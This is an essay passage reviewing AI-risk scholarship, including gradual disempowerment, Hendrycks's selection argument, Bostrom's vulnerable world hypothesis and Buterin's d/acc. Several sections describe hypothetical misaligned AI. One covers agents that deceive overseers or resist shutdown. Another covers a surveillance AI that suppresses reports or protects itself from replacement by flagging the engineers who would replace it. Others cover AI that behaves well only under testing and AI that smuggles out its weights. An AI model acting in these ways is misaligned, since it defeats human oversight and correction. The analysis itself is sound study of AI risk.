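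Hammond concludes that the order of AI risks matters because an earlier period of anarchy can destroy the institutions people will need when AI itself becomes dangerous. This argument connects the anarchy failure to misaligned AI more clearly than his later work with Bullock and Krier does. But his timing depends heavily on the stipulation about alignment. If large models became hard to control in 2030, the state would still have some power to respond but would not have had much time to prepare.

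### Why states need people

Hammond worries about how strong the state will be. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask why a strong state would keep listening to its people. Their argument about the state has five steps:

1. States serve people for two reasons. People can vote, go to court and protest, and states also need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
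2. The second reason matters at least as much as the first. Rulers expanded education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders.
3. AI could remove this need. A government could tax the profits of AI companies, use autonomous weapons and surveillance to keep order, and give administrative and legal work to AI systems.
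4. Governments will have strong reasons to do so. AI could make administration cheaper, and countries that keep relying on people may fall behind their rivals. If the systems stay under control, they also won't take bribes or challenge authority on principle.
5. A state that no longer needs its people loses little by ignoring them, and surveillance makes it harder for them to resist. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to advise them and to write and carry out the laws.

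Kulveit and colleagues write that none of this requires "deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", because people and institutions following their own incentives would be enough. In the milder version, people may be rich and safe but have little influence. In the more extreme version, the state treats them as a nuisance or a threat, and they struggle to keep even basic freedoms.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model can show what this would do to the corridor. In the earlier example with invented numbers, extra capacity was worth 1 minus the gap between the two sides, and upkeep was 0.5. Suppose strikes and tax revolts lose most of their force, and each unit of society's capacity counts for only 40% as much in the contest. Extra capacity is then worth at most 0.4 to society, less than the 0.5 upkeep. Society stops investing even if it starts at full strength, and the state settles at 0.5, the despotic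 outcome. Kulveit and colleagues don't use this model, and the 40% is arbitrary, but the calculation shows how a country could leave the corridor without changing its constitution.

Van Noort argues that factory work gave ordinary people power over autocrats. If so, replacing workers could take some of that power away. Bullock, Hammond and Krier cite Van Noort's argument as history but do not apply it to AGI.

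Hammond and Kulveit et al. also draw opposite conclusions about how declining wages would affect government. In Hammond's scenario, the government fails to tax the new income and withers away. Kulveit et al. expect it to tax AI profits successfully and so become independent of its citizens. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether governments can tax AI companies, and a government that avoids withering away by taxing them could stop depending on its citizens.

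Some people would welcome a state that needs less human labour. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), a self-described classical liberal calls the state a "tragic necessity" and is intrigued by the possibility that AI could take over enough of the state's core functions to allow new forms of civilisation. Whether this would make people freer depends on who, if anyone, could overrule the AI.

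### How well the argument holds up

The closest real examples of states that don't need their people are rentier states, which live on oil or other external income. Their rulers need less tax from citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. This is evidence that a state's dependence on its citizens matters, but the evidence is limited. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a large income from other sources. But Norway still taxes its citizens and relies on them to staff its government and army, and no country has yet had to keep its democracy after it stopped needing people for almost anything.

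Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the rest of society cannot be relied on to correct a state that stops serving people, because influence between institutions can just as easily do harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its wealth to shape laws and public attitudes. Solving one problem can also make another worse. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people from unemployment but gains leverage over them. These examples show that checks and balances can fail, but not that voters would let all of them fail while they could still prevent it.

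Kulveit and colleagues think prevention would be hard even if people saw the problem coming. Companies that profit from replacing workers would lobby against restrictions. A country that gave up some of AI's benefits to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in the countries whose people have the least power. An effective treaty would considerably weaken the last point, which is about coordination between states.

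*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that this scenario and a related one by Kasirzadeh assume uninterrupted technological progress. The objection is fair, because a society in serious disorder might not be able to keep building data centres and training better models. An interruption would help most if it came early. Once AI could replace most workers and soldiers, halting progress would not make the state need people again.

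Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the problem first, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how complex legislation has become. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets and tax AI revenue. AI delegates could represent people's interests in negotiations that move too fast for humans. But the more money a restriction costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, so Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. They admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

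AI is closest to a hazard in this account. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the result of many agents interacting, with no single agent responsible. Unlike in a faulty reactor, every component may work as designed. Making each AI system more obedient would not solve the problem. Obedient AI soldiers might make it worse, because replacing human soldiers would remove one of the existing checks, an army's ability to refuse orders.

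### AI agents in a state of nature

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, starts from similar competitive pressures but treats AI agents as actors. Hendrycks argues that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection. AI agents vary because companies give them different goals and constraints. Companies copy the designs that work well, and designs better at surviving and spreading become more common.

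Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable and safe. It will tend to win business, and other companies will copy it. As months pass without an obvious mistake, companies check their agents less. Agents that manipulate their overseers or make themselves hard to switch off then last longer than those that don't. Hendrycks calls the result selfishness, meaning that agents pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. He thinks it can appear even if nobody designs it.

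The agent in this story starts as an unscrupulous owner's tool, but by the end its behaviour serves its own survival and its owner's motives no longer explain it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends only on the first half of this process, in which competition leads people to hand over decisions. The second half of Hendrycks's account is less certain. Selection favours deception only where it gives the agent an advantage and people fail to detect it, but customers have good reasons to avoid agents that deceive them, and developers can deliberately select for honesty.

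Hobbes argued that people needed a Leviathan because life without a common power was a war of all against all. Hendrycks applies this reasoning to AI agents and considers an "AI Leviathan" in which AIs would keep other AIs in order. Hammond uses the same phrase for a surveillance state in which AI helps rulers control people. In Hendrycks's version, AIs are both the unruly population and the sovereign. Acemoglu and Robinson's Leviathan stays shackled because people can organise against it, but humans might have no such power over a Leviathan made of AIs.

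## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis: AI as a guard, a weapon and a footnote

Hendrycks considers an AI Leviathan that would keep other AIs in order. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks whether humanity might need a similarly powerful authority to keep people in order, which would use AI as one of its tools.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one only by luck.

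### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
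- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations. There is a large population of actors, both people and states, with a "wide and recognizably human distribution of motives". Many want things like money, power and comfort. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

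Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade. As a share of population, 15% is more than double the deaths from both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. Even people who distrust state surveillance might accept much more of it if the alternative were the occasional destruction of a whole region.

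Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it covers all possible future technologies.

Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Fire would be almost unknown. But once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, any of them could set the planet on fire. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows why a long history without disaster is weak evidence of safety.

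### Four types of vulnerability

In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is extremely likely to devastate civilisation. Bostrom's main example is the bomb made of glass, metal and a battery. A technology that is harder to use can still qualify if it does more damage. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

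In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which each side can track the other's missile submarines, so whoever strikes first can destroy the other's ability to retaliate. Fear that the other side will attack could then be enough to start a war, even if neither side wants one.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to devastation. Bostrom's example is a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. He thinks half the world's population might contribute to a comparable disaster to save less than 1% of their annual income.

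In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk and people devastate civilisation by accident. The scientists who planned the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of about 6 megatons. The bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that physicists made this mistake and not an error in the earlier calculation of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

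An accident counts as Type-0 only if the people responsible would have gone ahead even with adequate coordination. If they knew about the risk and took it because they feared a rival would get there first, Bostrom classifies the case as Type-2a.

### Two general remedies

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world and thinks two of them have limited promise. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. People could still slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, an idea close to Buterin's d/acc, but this would not help if protection remained much harder than destruction.

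Changing people's motives would do little against weapons of mass destruction that are easy to make, because a few remaining fanatics could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who would destroy civilization if they could (the "apocalyptic residual") might reduce the risk from such weapons (the "Type-1" risk) by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so there is only a small chance that halving the number of fanatics would make the difference.

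The other two remedies are extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. Policing mainly addresses Type-1, because it stops individuals and small groups. Governance is the main remedy for Type-2a, and often for Type-2b, because it stops states from attacking one another or ignoring a shared problem. Some cases need both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every state would have to police its citizens, and global governance would be needed to compel the states that valued privacy too much to do so voluntarily.

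Bostrom writes that the two remedies together would stabilise most vulnerabilities, "making it safe to continue scientific and technological development". He acknowledges that they could also help despots suppress rebellion or let a world government block political progress permanently. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. Under the hypothesis, one superpower dominant enough to impose order on everyone else would be enough.

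### AI as a guard and a weapon

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", which he describes in deliberately Orwellian terms. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously upload video and sound. AI algorithms classify the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. When they detect something suspicious, they send the feed to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Bostrom calculates that the system could cover the whole world for about US$140 per person per year, less than 1% of GDP.

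AI is a tool here that sorts surveillance footage for the state and helps human overseers watch for abuse by officers. The main danger is that the state will use the system for oppression. Bostrom suggests that cryptography and "some machine learning" could help make the system harder to misuse, for example by requiring permission from several independent parties.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* describes a similar danger, that surveillance might be necessary to stop people from misusing AI but then undergo "mission creep" and lead to totalitarianism.

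Bostrom treats AI as a weapon when he lists it with biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing and swarms of killer drones as technologies that could make a first strike attractive. In a note, he adds that advances in AI, drones and remote sensing already threaten nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals. AI is a tool here too, because states decide whether to attack.

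### AI in the footnotes

Note 29 describes a race to build superintelligence in which a leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. Bostrom presents this as a real-world version of the Type-2a vulnerability and cites a model of racing developers that he built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. He treats the developers as the actors and the AI as a hazard. He does not say what would make the AI unsafe, so the danger could come from goals of its own, but he does not describe any.

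In note 48, Bostrom imagines political leaders willing to kill a very large part of their populations to keep power or gain resources. Today this would usually provoke revolts and ruin the economy, but a centralised AI police force could suppress the revolts, and robots could replace the workers. Bostrom treats this as a special case of Type-2a, so tyranny can be one of the disasters the hypothesis covers as well as a side effect of the remedies.

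Bostrom thinks the same technology would often reduce a ruler's incentive to kill. AI police could keep the ruler in power without a massacre, and an automated economy could give everyone a high standard of living at little cost. This is more optimistic than Kulveit and colleagues' view of states that no longer need their people, but Bostrom is discussing only mass killing. He treats the AI police purely as a tool, since both the threat and the reassurance depend on the police obeying the ruler.

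The closest the paper comes to an AI actor is in note 14, on why delaying progress might be harmful. Bostrom mentions "superintelligent constituencies" that might be impatient for humanity to reach some advancement. They have preferences and influence, but he does not say they are AIs, and they play no part in devastating civilisation.

### Actors with human motives

Bostrom's definition of the semi-anarchic condition is also hard to apply to AI actors, because it refers to actors with a recognisably human distribution of motives. An AI with a goal nobody gave it might not fit that description. It would not necessarily belong to the apocalyptic residual either, since it might harm people because they were in the way of something useful to it, without wanting to destroy civilisation or having to sacrifice anything.

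Nielsen notices part of this problem in his 2023 notes. He writes that categories such as "governance" and "diverse motivations" might have different and perhaps unclear meanings for life forms very different from humans. He then accepts Bostrom's definition without pursuing the point.

Bostrom's definition of the semi-anarchic condition includes a human distribution of motives. If AI systems with non-human goals replaced people and states as the world's main actors, the world would leave that condition in one respect, but people could be in greater danger than before. Bostrom counts the world as stabilised only if it leaves the condition in a way that prevents catastrophe, so this does not refute his hypothesis. It does mean that an authority strong enough to end anarchy may not be safe, even if no human tyrant controls it.

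### Where misaligned AI fits

Suppose a company has built a misaligned AI capable of devastating civilisation, suspects that it is unsafe, and launches it anyway because a rival is about to launch a worse one. This case is Type-2a, as in note 29. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) similarly separates malicious use from an AI race, in which competition compels people to deploy unsafe AIs or cede control to them.

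If the world's developers coordinate well and agree that an AI system is safe enough, but turn out to be wrong, the disaster is Type-0. The risk could be harder to find through testing than the one at Castle Bravo. Lithium behaves the same whether or not anyone is studying it, so another experiment could have revealed the mistake. But a misaligned AI might behave well because it is being tested, so another successful test might only make the developers more confident.

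If anyone can run a dangerous AI system, the case resembles Type-1, but it fits Bostrom's definition only if members of the apocalyptic residual cause the devastation. Someone who runs the AI to manage a shop, unaware that it might seize other computers, is not one of them. Bostrom notes that Type-0 could be viewed as an extreme form of Type-1 that requires no ill-intentioned actors, which would cover this person. But his examples of Type-0 involve a few experts who make one bad decision. Here, millions of people might each take a risk for ordinary reasons, so screening users for violent intentions would not help.

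Misaligned AI could also contribute to a Type-2b disaster, in which many small actions add up. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts sudden, decisive catastrophes with smaller, connected disruptions that gradually accumulate until they cross critical thresholds. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would fit this type, and misaligned systems would make it worse.

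Bostrom's typology can therefore describe most of the ways people might release a misaligned AI. It classifies the human decision to build or launch the system, but covers much less of what the system does next. This is usually enough for an ordinary hazard, but a misaligned AI might respond to what people do after its release.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis is the best way to understand the danger from superintelligence, because faster scientific discovery could make catastrophic weapons easier to develop. He also argues that alignment research can increase the danger, because companies and armies find controllable systems more attractive. This is why alignment alone would not be enough. But an AI could also do enormous damage without inventing anything, if people had already put it in charge of factories, power grids and robots.

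### A million people and a million copies

Bostrom's argument for Type-1 depends on large numbers of independent people. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment could deter, which would be more than 8,000 people among eight billion. Some of them would use a bomb that was easy to make, however many other people behaved responsibly.

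If *n* people act independently and each has a probability *p* of doing something destructive, the probability that at least one does it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a million people with a one-in-a-million chance each, this is about 63%.

Now suppose the million actors are copies of one AI model. They have the same weights, so they share any disposition that training produced. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the model is destructive, and all the copies would act on that disposition, the chance that at least one copy acts destructively is only one in a million, but if one does, all million do. The average number of destructive actors is one in both cases.

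If one attacker is enough to cause a disaster, the independent people are far more dangerous than the copies. If it takes a hundred, the people are almost harmless, because a group that contains one attacker on average will practically never contain a hundred. The copies would supply a million attackers at once, and they would not have to find and recruit one another.

One in a million is also much less meaningful for a new model than for people. Researchers can use crime records to estimate how often people commit certain acts, but a new model has no such record. If its developers think there is a 5% chance that it has a destructive disposition, adding more copies doesn't raise that probability but does increase the damage if the model has one.

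Large numbers can still matter in two ways. First, copies of a model receive different instructions and information. If each of a million copies independently has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting something that triggers destructive behaviour, the chance that at least one does is again 63%. Second, developers keep training new models. If a hundred models have independent dispositions and each has a 1% chance of being destructive, the chance that at least one is destructive is also 63%. Real models are not fully independent, because developers often use similar data and methods.

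Policing also changes when the potential attackers are copies of one AI model. To find one dangerous person in a million, the police may have to watch everybody. Researchers could learn about a million copies by studying one, provided it behaves the same way outside the laboratory. If they found a problem, they could retrain the model and replace every copy. Bostrom gives up on changing motives as a remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities because nobody can reform every fanatic, but this approach is much more promising for AI. But if the researchers miss the problem, the police may face a million attackers instead of one.

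### Before and after launch

Global governance is most useful before a dangerous AI is launched. Bostrom wants it to be able to regulate development races and the deployment of potential black-ball technologies. A world authority that could stop every developer from launching too early would remove the fear that drives a race. If anyone could run a dangerous system, officers doing preventive policing could look for people running one illegally. But they would be harder to find than people with an illegal bomb, because an officer watching a programmer could not easily tell from the code what the finished system would do.

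Neither remedy prevents a Type-0 disaster if the authorities believe the system is safe. Bostrom says more caution by the leading developer could help, but only if less cautious developers don't rush in afterwards. Governance could hold those developers back while researchers kept looking for problems. He notes that leaders with greater powers of surveillance might be either more or less prone to the foolish decisions that increase Type-0 risk.

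After launch, the Panopticon would be much less useful, because AI systems can exchange messages without a keyboard or a screen. The Panopticon is designed to watch people, and Bostrom thinks it would also cover their computers because its cameras would show what they typed and what was on their screens. It might still catch a human accomplice, such as the criminal whom Shah and colleagues imagine helping an AI smuggle out its weights. A world authority could also order every country to shut down the same system, but that would work only while people still controlled the computers and could manage without the AI.

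Bostrom argues that the remedies must be ready in advance, because a surveillance system takes years to build and people might have only hours or days of warning. His argument applies even more strongly to misaligned AI, which might resist any remedy introduced after it gained power.

In his 2023 notes, Nielsen proposes a different kind of surveillance. He argues that efforts to make AI provably safe work only if good actors build superintelligence. He would prefer "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic risks while giving strong guarantees of privacy and freedom, and he hopes safe superintelligence would follow from it. He leaves the design for future work. Such surveillance might stop a criminal from building a dangerous AI, but it would not stop a licensed company from launching a misaligned one by mistake unless the surveillance could also examine the AI.

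Surveillance might also enlarge the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to destroy civilisation. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* names this danger after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalises people, so a creeping police state could create more such people and then need still more surveillance to control them. The novel isn't evidence of how often this happens, but he also draws on historical scholarship about totalitarian movements.

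Ćirković considers only human actors, but AI can become dangerous without having a grievance. His alternative to surveillance is more relevant to AI. He wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance so that people can identify the dangerous ones and avoid developing them. This approach is useful against misaligned AI because it works before anyone has built the system.

### If the guard is misaligned

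The Panopticon would need AI because people could not watch eight billion video feeds around the clock. Freedom officers see only the footage that the algorithms send them, so they depend on the algorithms to select it correctly.

If the system overlooks someone building a bomb, it has malfunctioned. If the state trains it to reduce the number of reported threats and it learns to stop reporting them, it is using unauthorised means. If engineers plan to replace it and it protects itself by flagging them as dangerous suspects, it is pursuing an unassigned goal.

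The last case requires a much more capable AI than Bostrom describes. His algorithms only classify activity, and human officers decide how to respond. Keeping humans in that role is a safeguard, but it would be expensive. A government that wanted to save money or respond faster would have reason to let AI make more of the decisions, until it had something like the AI police force in note 48.

Bostrom's other safeguards mostly protect against people, and none of them reveals what the AI has left out. Overseers watch the officers, and several independent parties might have to approve any use of the system. In another version, the system sends suspicious footage anonymously to 100 random citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them vote to investigate.

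Bostrom recognises that a well-intentioned surveillance project could have bugs that appear only after a period of normal operation. Officers could look for these bugs by reviewing a random sample of footage that the AI had not flagged. This would help them detect many malfunctions, as well as a system that had learned to report less. It would not help much if the AI could alter the footage or predict which recordings the officers would check.

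Bostrom suggests states could build a surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused until an emergency. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky, because the wrong people might activate it. A misaligned AI with access to the system could also activate it, and the humans nominally in charge might not realise they had lost control.

### A limit of scope, not of belief

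Bostrom's other work treats AI as a potential actor with its own goals, though someone who had read only the 2019 paper might conclude that he sees it as an instrument. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argues that a machine much more intelligent than people could take control of the future and pursue goals they never intended. He describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way. On his website, he complains that humanity has mostly been idle since the book came out.

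Bostrom had made the case for AI as an actor five years before he published the vulnerable world hypothesis. The later paper presents a general theory of dangerous technology, with superintelligence as one example among many. Nielsen's 2023 notes support this reading. He thinks it is a mistake to approach the hypothesis mainly through superintelligence and that people should first consider it on its own merits.

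Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists "catastrophic misalignment" among the risks of developing superintelligence. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 if the launch succeeds. If the launch has probability *x* of immediately killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97%.

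The threshold depends heavily on how long people are assumed to live after a successful launch. If a launch gave them only 60 years instead of 1,400, the same calculation would put the threshold at about 33%. The model also counts only people already alive, so it leaves out the loss of all future generations. In the introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set aside an analysis focused on existential risk and that the best timing overall depends on factors he did not cover.

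Even here, Bostrom models misaligned AI as a hazard. When he adds timing, the probability of catastrophe falls gradually as safety research advances, just as surgery becomes safer when surgeons improve their methods. The AI in the model does not react to the research or try to appear safer than it is. This simplification is reasonable for a paper about timing, and it shows that a writer can believe AI might be an actor and still leave its choices out of a model.

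Bostrom also suggests that aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. In the 2019 paper, he gave these jobs to global governance and preventive policing. For many settings of the model, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

He has not settled on one way to govern this process. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he describes a model he calls "basically the status quo", in contrast to proposals for a Manhattan Project or a new international organisation. He says he does not have very high conviction in it and wants people to be able to compare it with other options.

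Bostrom also considers AI systems as possible members of society, which makes them actors but not necessarily enemies. On his website, he introduces *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a paper he wrote with Shulman, by saying that AIs may come to have moral status and political rights and that humans will need a way to live alongside them. *What can we say about the cosmic host* discusses another of his ideas, that powerful beings elsewhere in the cosmos may have norms that a superintelligence could discover and follow.

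Misaligned AI is outside the 2019 paper's scope, but leaving it out still limits the paper's claim about remedies. Surveillance and world government might make it safe to keep developing most technologies, if people remained in control of both.

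## Buterin's defensive accelerationism: superintelligence as a danger in its own right

Bostrom's remedies for a vulnerable world would give somebody the power to watch everyone, and Vitalik Buterin wants protection that does not. He proposed defensive accelerationism (d/acc) in *My techno-optimism*, a November 2023 essay that Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes the essay at length and comments on it.

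Buterin thinks technology has done far more good than harm, and that delaying it by even a decade would be extremely harmful. But he thinks some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that people have to choose which ones to speed up because companies seeking profit will not automatically choose the better ones. The "d" in "d/acc" can stand for differential, which means developing some technologies faster than others, as well as for defensive, decentralised and democratic.

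### Why cheap defence might protect freedom

In *d/acc*, a follow-up to the first essay, Buterin (2025) argues that liberal and democratic societies do best where defence is easy. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest. On this account, anarchy leads to tyranny because people who can't protect themselves accept a protector, who then stays in power permanently. Making self-defence easy is meant to prevent both.

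Buterin's main example is Switzerland, which is easy to trade with and hard to invade. He also mentions Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia whose peoples lived largely outside the control of states. Acemoglu and Robinson credit the Swiss cantons' assemblies and confederation rather than the difficulty of invading. Montenegro, also mountainous, remained without an effective state. Being hard to invade may help keep despots out, but it doesn't create institutions that protect people from their neighbours.

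Buterin also draws on his experience with Gitcoin Grants, which funds projects in the Ethereum community. It uses quadratic funding, a system of matching donations in which many small donors count for more than one large donor. After some Twitter influencers received large sums, he proposed letting people pay $1 to reduce a project's funding, but many people hated the idea. He concluded that decentralised groups are much worse at responding to harm than at rewarding good work, and noted that mob justice is the usual example of decentralised justice going wrong. If he is right, a technology that blocks harm has a further advantage, because the community has to decide whom to punish less often.

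Buterin explains why d/acc has several parts by considering what happens when people drop one. Those who want decentralisation and speed but neglect defence may avoid the particular dictatorship they fear. They would still face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody taking power as a protector.

People who want defence but neglect decentralisation may end up with something like Bostrom's freedom tags. Buterin objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He says research funded by several major governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The origin of the virus is still disputed, but the example of the World Health Organization does not depend on it.

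Those who want decentralised defence without acceleration have to slow technology down everywhere, and whoever cheats gets ahead. Buterin acknowledges that restraint has worked in some cases, including nuclear non-proliferation so far, but doesn't think it can work forever.

### Four kinds of defence

The programme covers biological, cyber, informational and physical defence. Buterin illustrates biological defence with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Prediction markets give a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. Most people do nothing special because their buildings already filter the air. Anyone who is worried can update a pocket tester to detect the virus from a single breath. Scientists expect to publish, within weeks, open-source instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility. About 60% of people wear masks when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive.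 Together with the filters, this ends the disease within two months without a lockdown.

Cyber defence includes sandboxing, which isolates a program so it can't damage the rest of the computer, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that code meets its specification. Ethereum needs both because a bug can let thieves take people's money, so Buterin thinks the blockchain industry is a good place to develop them.

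Informational defence helps people work out what is true when others try to mislead them. Buterin's examples include prediction markets and Community Notes, the system on X that lets users add corrections to posts. He also wants wider use of zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else. In the 2042 story, these proofs let thousands of people share air-quality data without giving up their privacy.

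Buterin says least about physical defence. One of his examples is solar power with batteries, which provides clean energy and makes a community less dependent on a central grid.

Sorting technologies into defensive and offensive is harder than these examples suggest. Nielsen points out that many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive, and that a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine. The vaccine would still be defensive, so asking whether someone could use a technology to kill people isn't enough to classify it. Buterin admits that any classification will be imperfect. Air filters are clearly defensive, but a program that finds bugs helps both developers who want to fix them and criminals who want to exploit them.

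### A new kind of mind

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin treats AI as more than a human instrument. He calls it "a new type of mind" that could overtake humans and become the dominant species on the planet. He thinks it could cause human extinction, though he says people should be wary of any speculative argument that depends on a long chain of events. He also thinks d/acc would be a good idea even if fears about AI turned out to be largely unfounded.

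Buterin's definition of AGI also describes an actor. In a post quoted by Coinlive, he imagines that all humans vanish, leaving behind an AI uploaded into a robot body. The AI counts as AGI if it could keep civilisation going by itself. For Buterin, this marks the change from a tool that constantly needs human input to a self-sufficient form of life. He admits that this would be very difficult to measure.

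According to ForkLog, Buterin considers the science-fiction picture of superintelligent machines obeying biological humans extremely unstable. The essay gives two reasons. The first is that a human giving orders to a superintelligence would know less and think less well than the machine, so civilisations that let machines decide would outcompete those that insisted on human control. As in Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, humans could lose control without any machine rebelling.

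The second reason does involve rebellion. Buterin asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old. Given long enough to talk, an adult could probably persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free. He thinks a superintelligence could similarly talk its way out of human control, and that humans could easily end up as its pets.

Nielsen thinks the argument about competition is plausible but too broad. Chess is very competitive, and computers play it far better than people, but humans still run the world championship. The counterexample is fair, but chess has rules that keep computers out of human tournaments. Markets and wars usually have no such rules, so people would have to create and enforce them.

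Buterin also worries about AI that does exactly what its owner wants. He notes that OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and fears that similar technology would let a political elite of 500, or even a board of five, control a country. In another of his examples, a dictator with an army of robots could get angry on social media at 11 p.m. and invade a neighbour before midnight. AI is a tool in these examples, so his account covers tyranny by people as well as loss of control to machines.

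This makes him reluctant to put one organisation in charge of superintelligence. He ran nine Twitter polls asking whether people would prefer advanced AI to be monopolised by a single body with a decade's head start or delayed by ten years for everyone. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. Nielsen notes that people who follow a co-founder of Ethereum are likely to distrust central control, so the polls are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

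Buterin also doubts the usual decentralised alternative, in which many companies build AIs and none becomes dominant. In his experience, keeping competing groups at similar strength is difficult even within Ethereum. An AI that improves itself might pull ahead very quickly, and once AIs are more powerful than humans, he thinks nothing could restore the balance. Nielsen agrees, because information industries often end up with one or a few winners.

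Buterin prefers a path that would eventually make superintelligence a close combination of human and machine. Developers would first build AI tools rather than highly autonomous agents, then connect people and machines more closely through virtual reality, sensors that read the electrical activity of muscles, and brain-computer interfaces. He hopes that human feedback at every step would keep the system from doing something people never wanted. Because these devices could read from and write to people's minds, he wants a security-focused open-source movement to take a leading role in building them.

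Buterin's own argument about competition is a problem for his plan to merge people with machines. If the machine part thinks much faster and better than the brain, people who let it make the decisions will tend to outperform those who keep stopping to check its decisions. They might keep their bodies and legal identities while deciding very little. Nielsen adds that technology gives power to the people who make it, even if it is open-source. He says he could in principle rewrite his browser, but in practice he has to use it as it is. He expects this dependence to deepen as technology becomes part of people.

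In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), Buterin discusses "sanctuary technology", systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom.

### Liability and the soft pause

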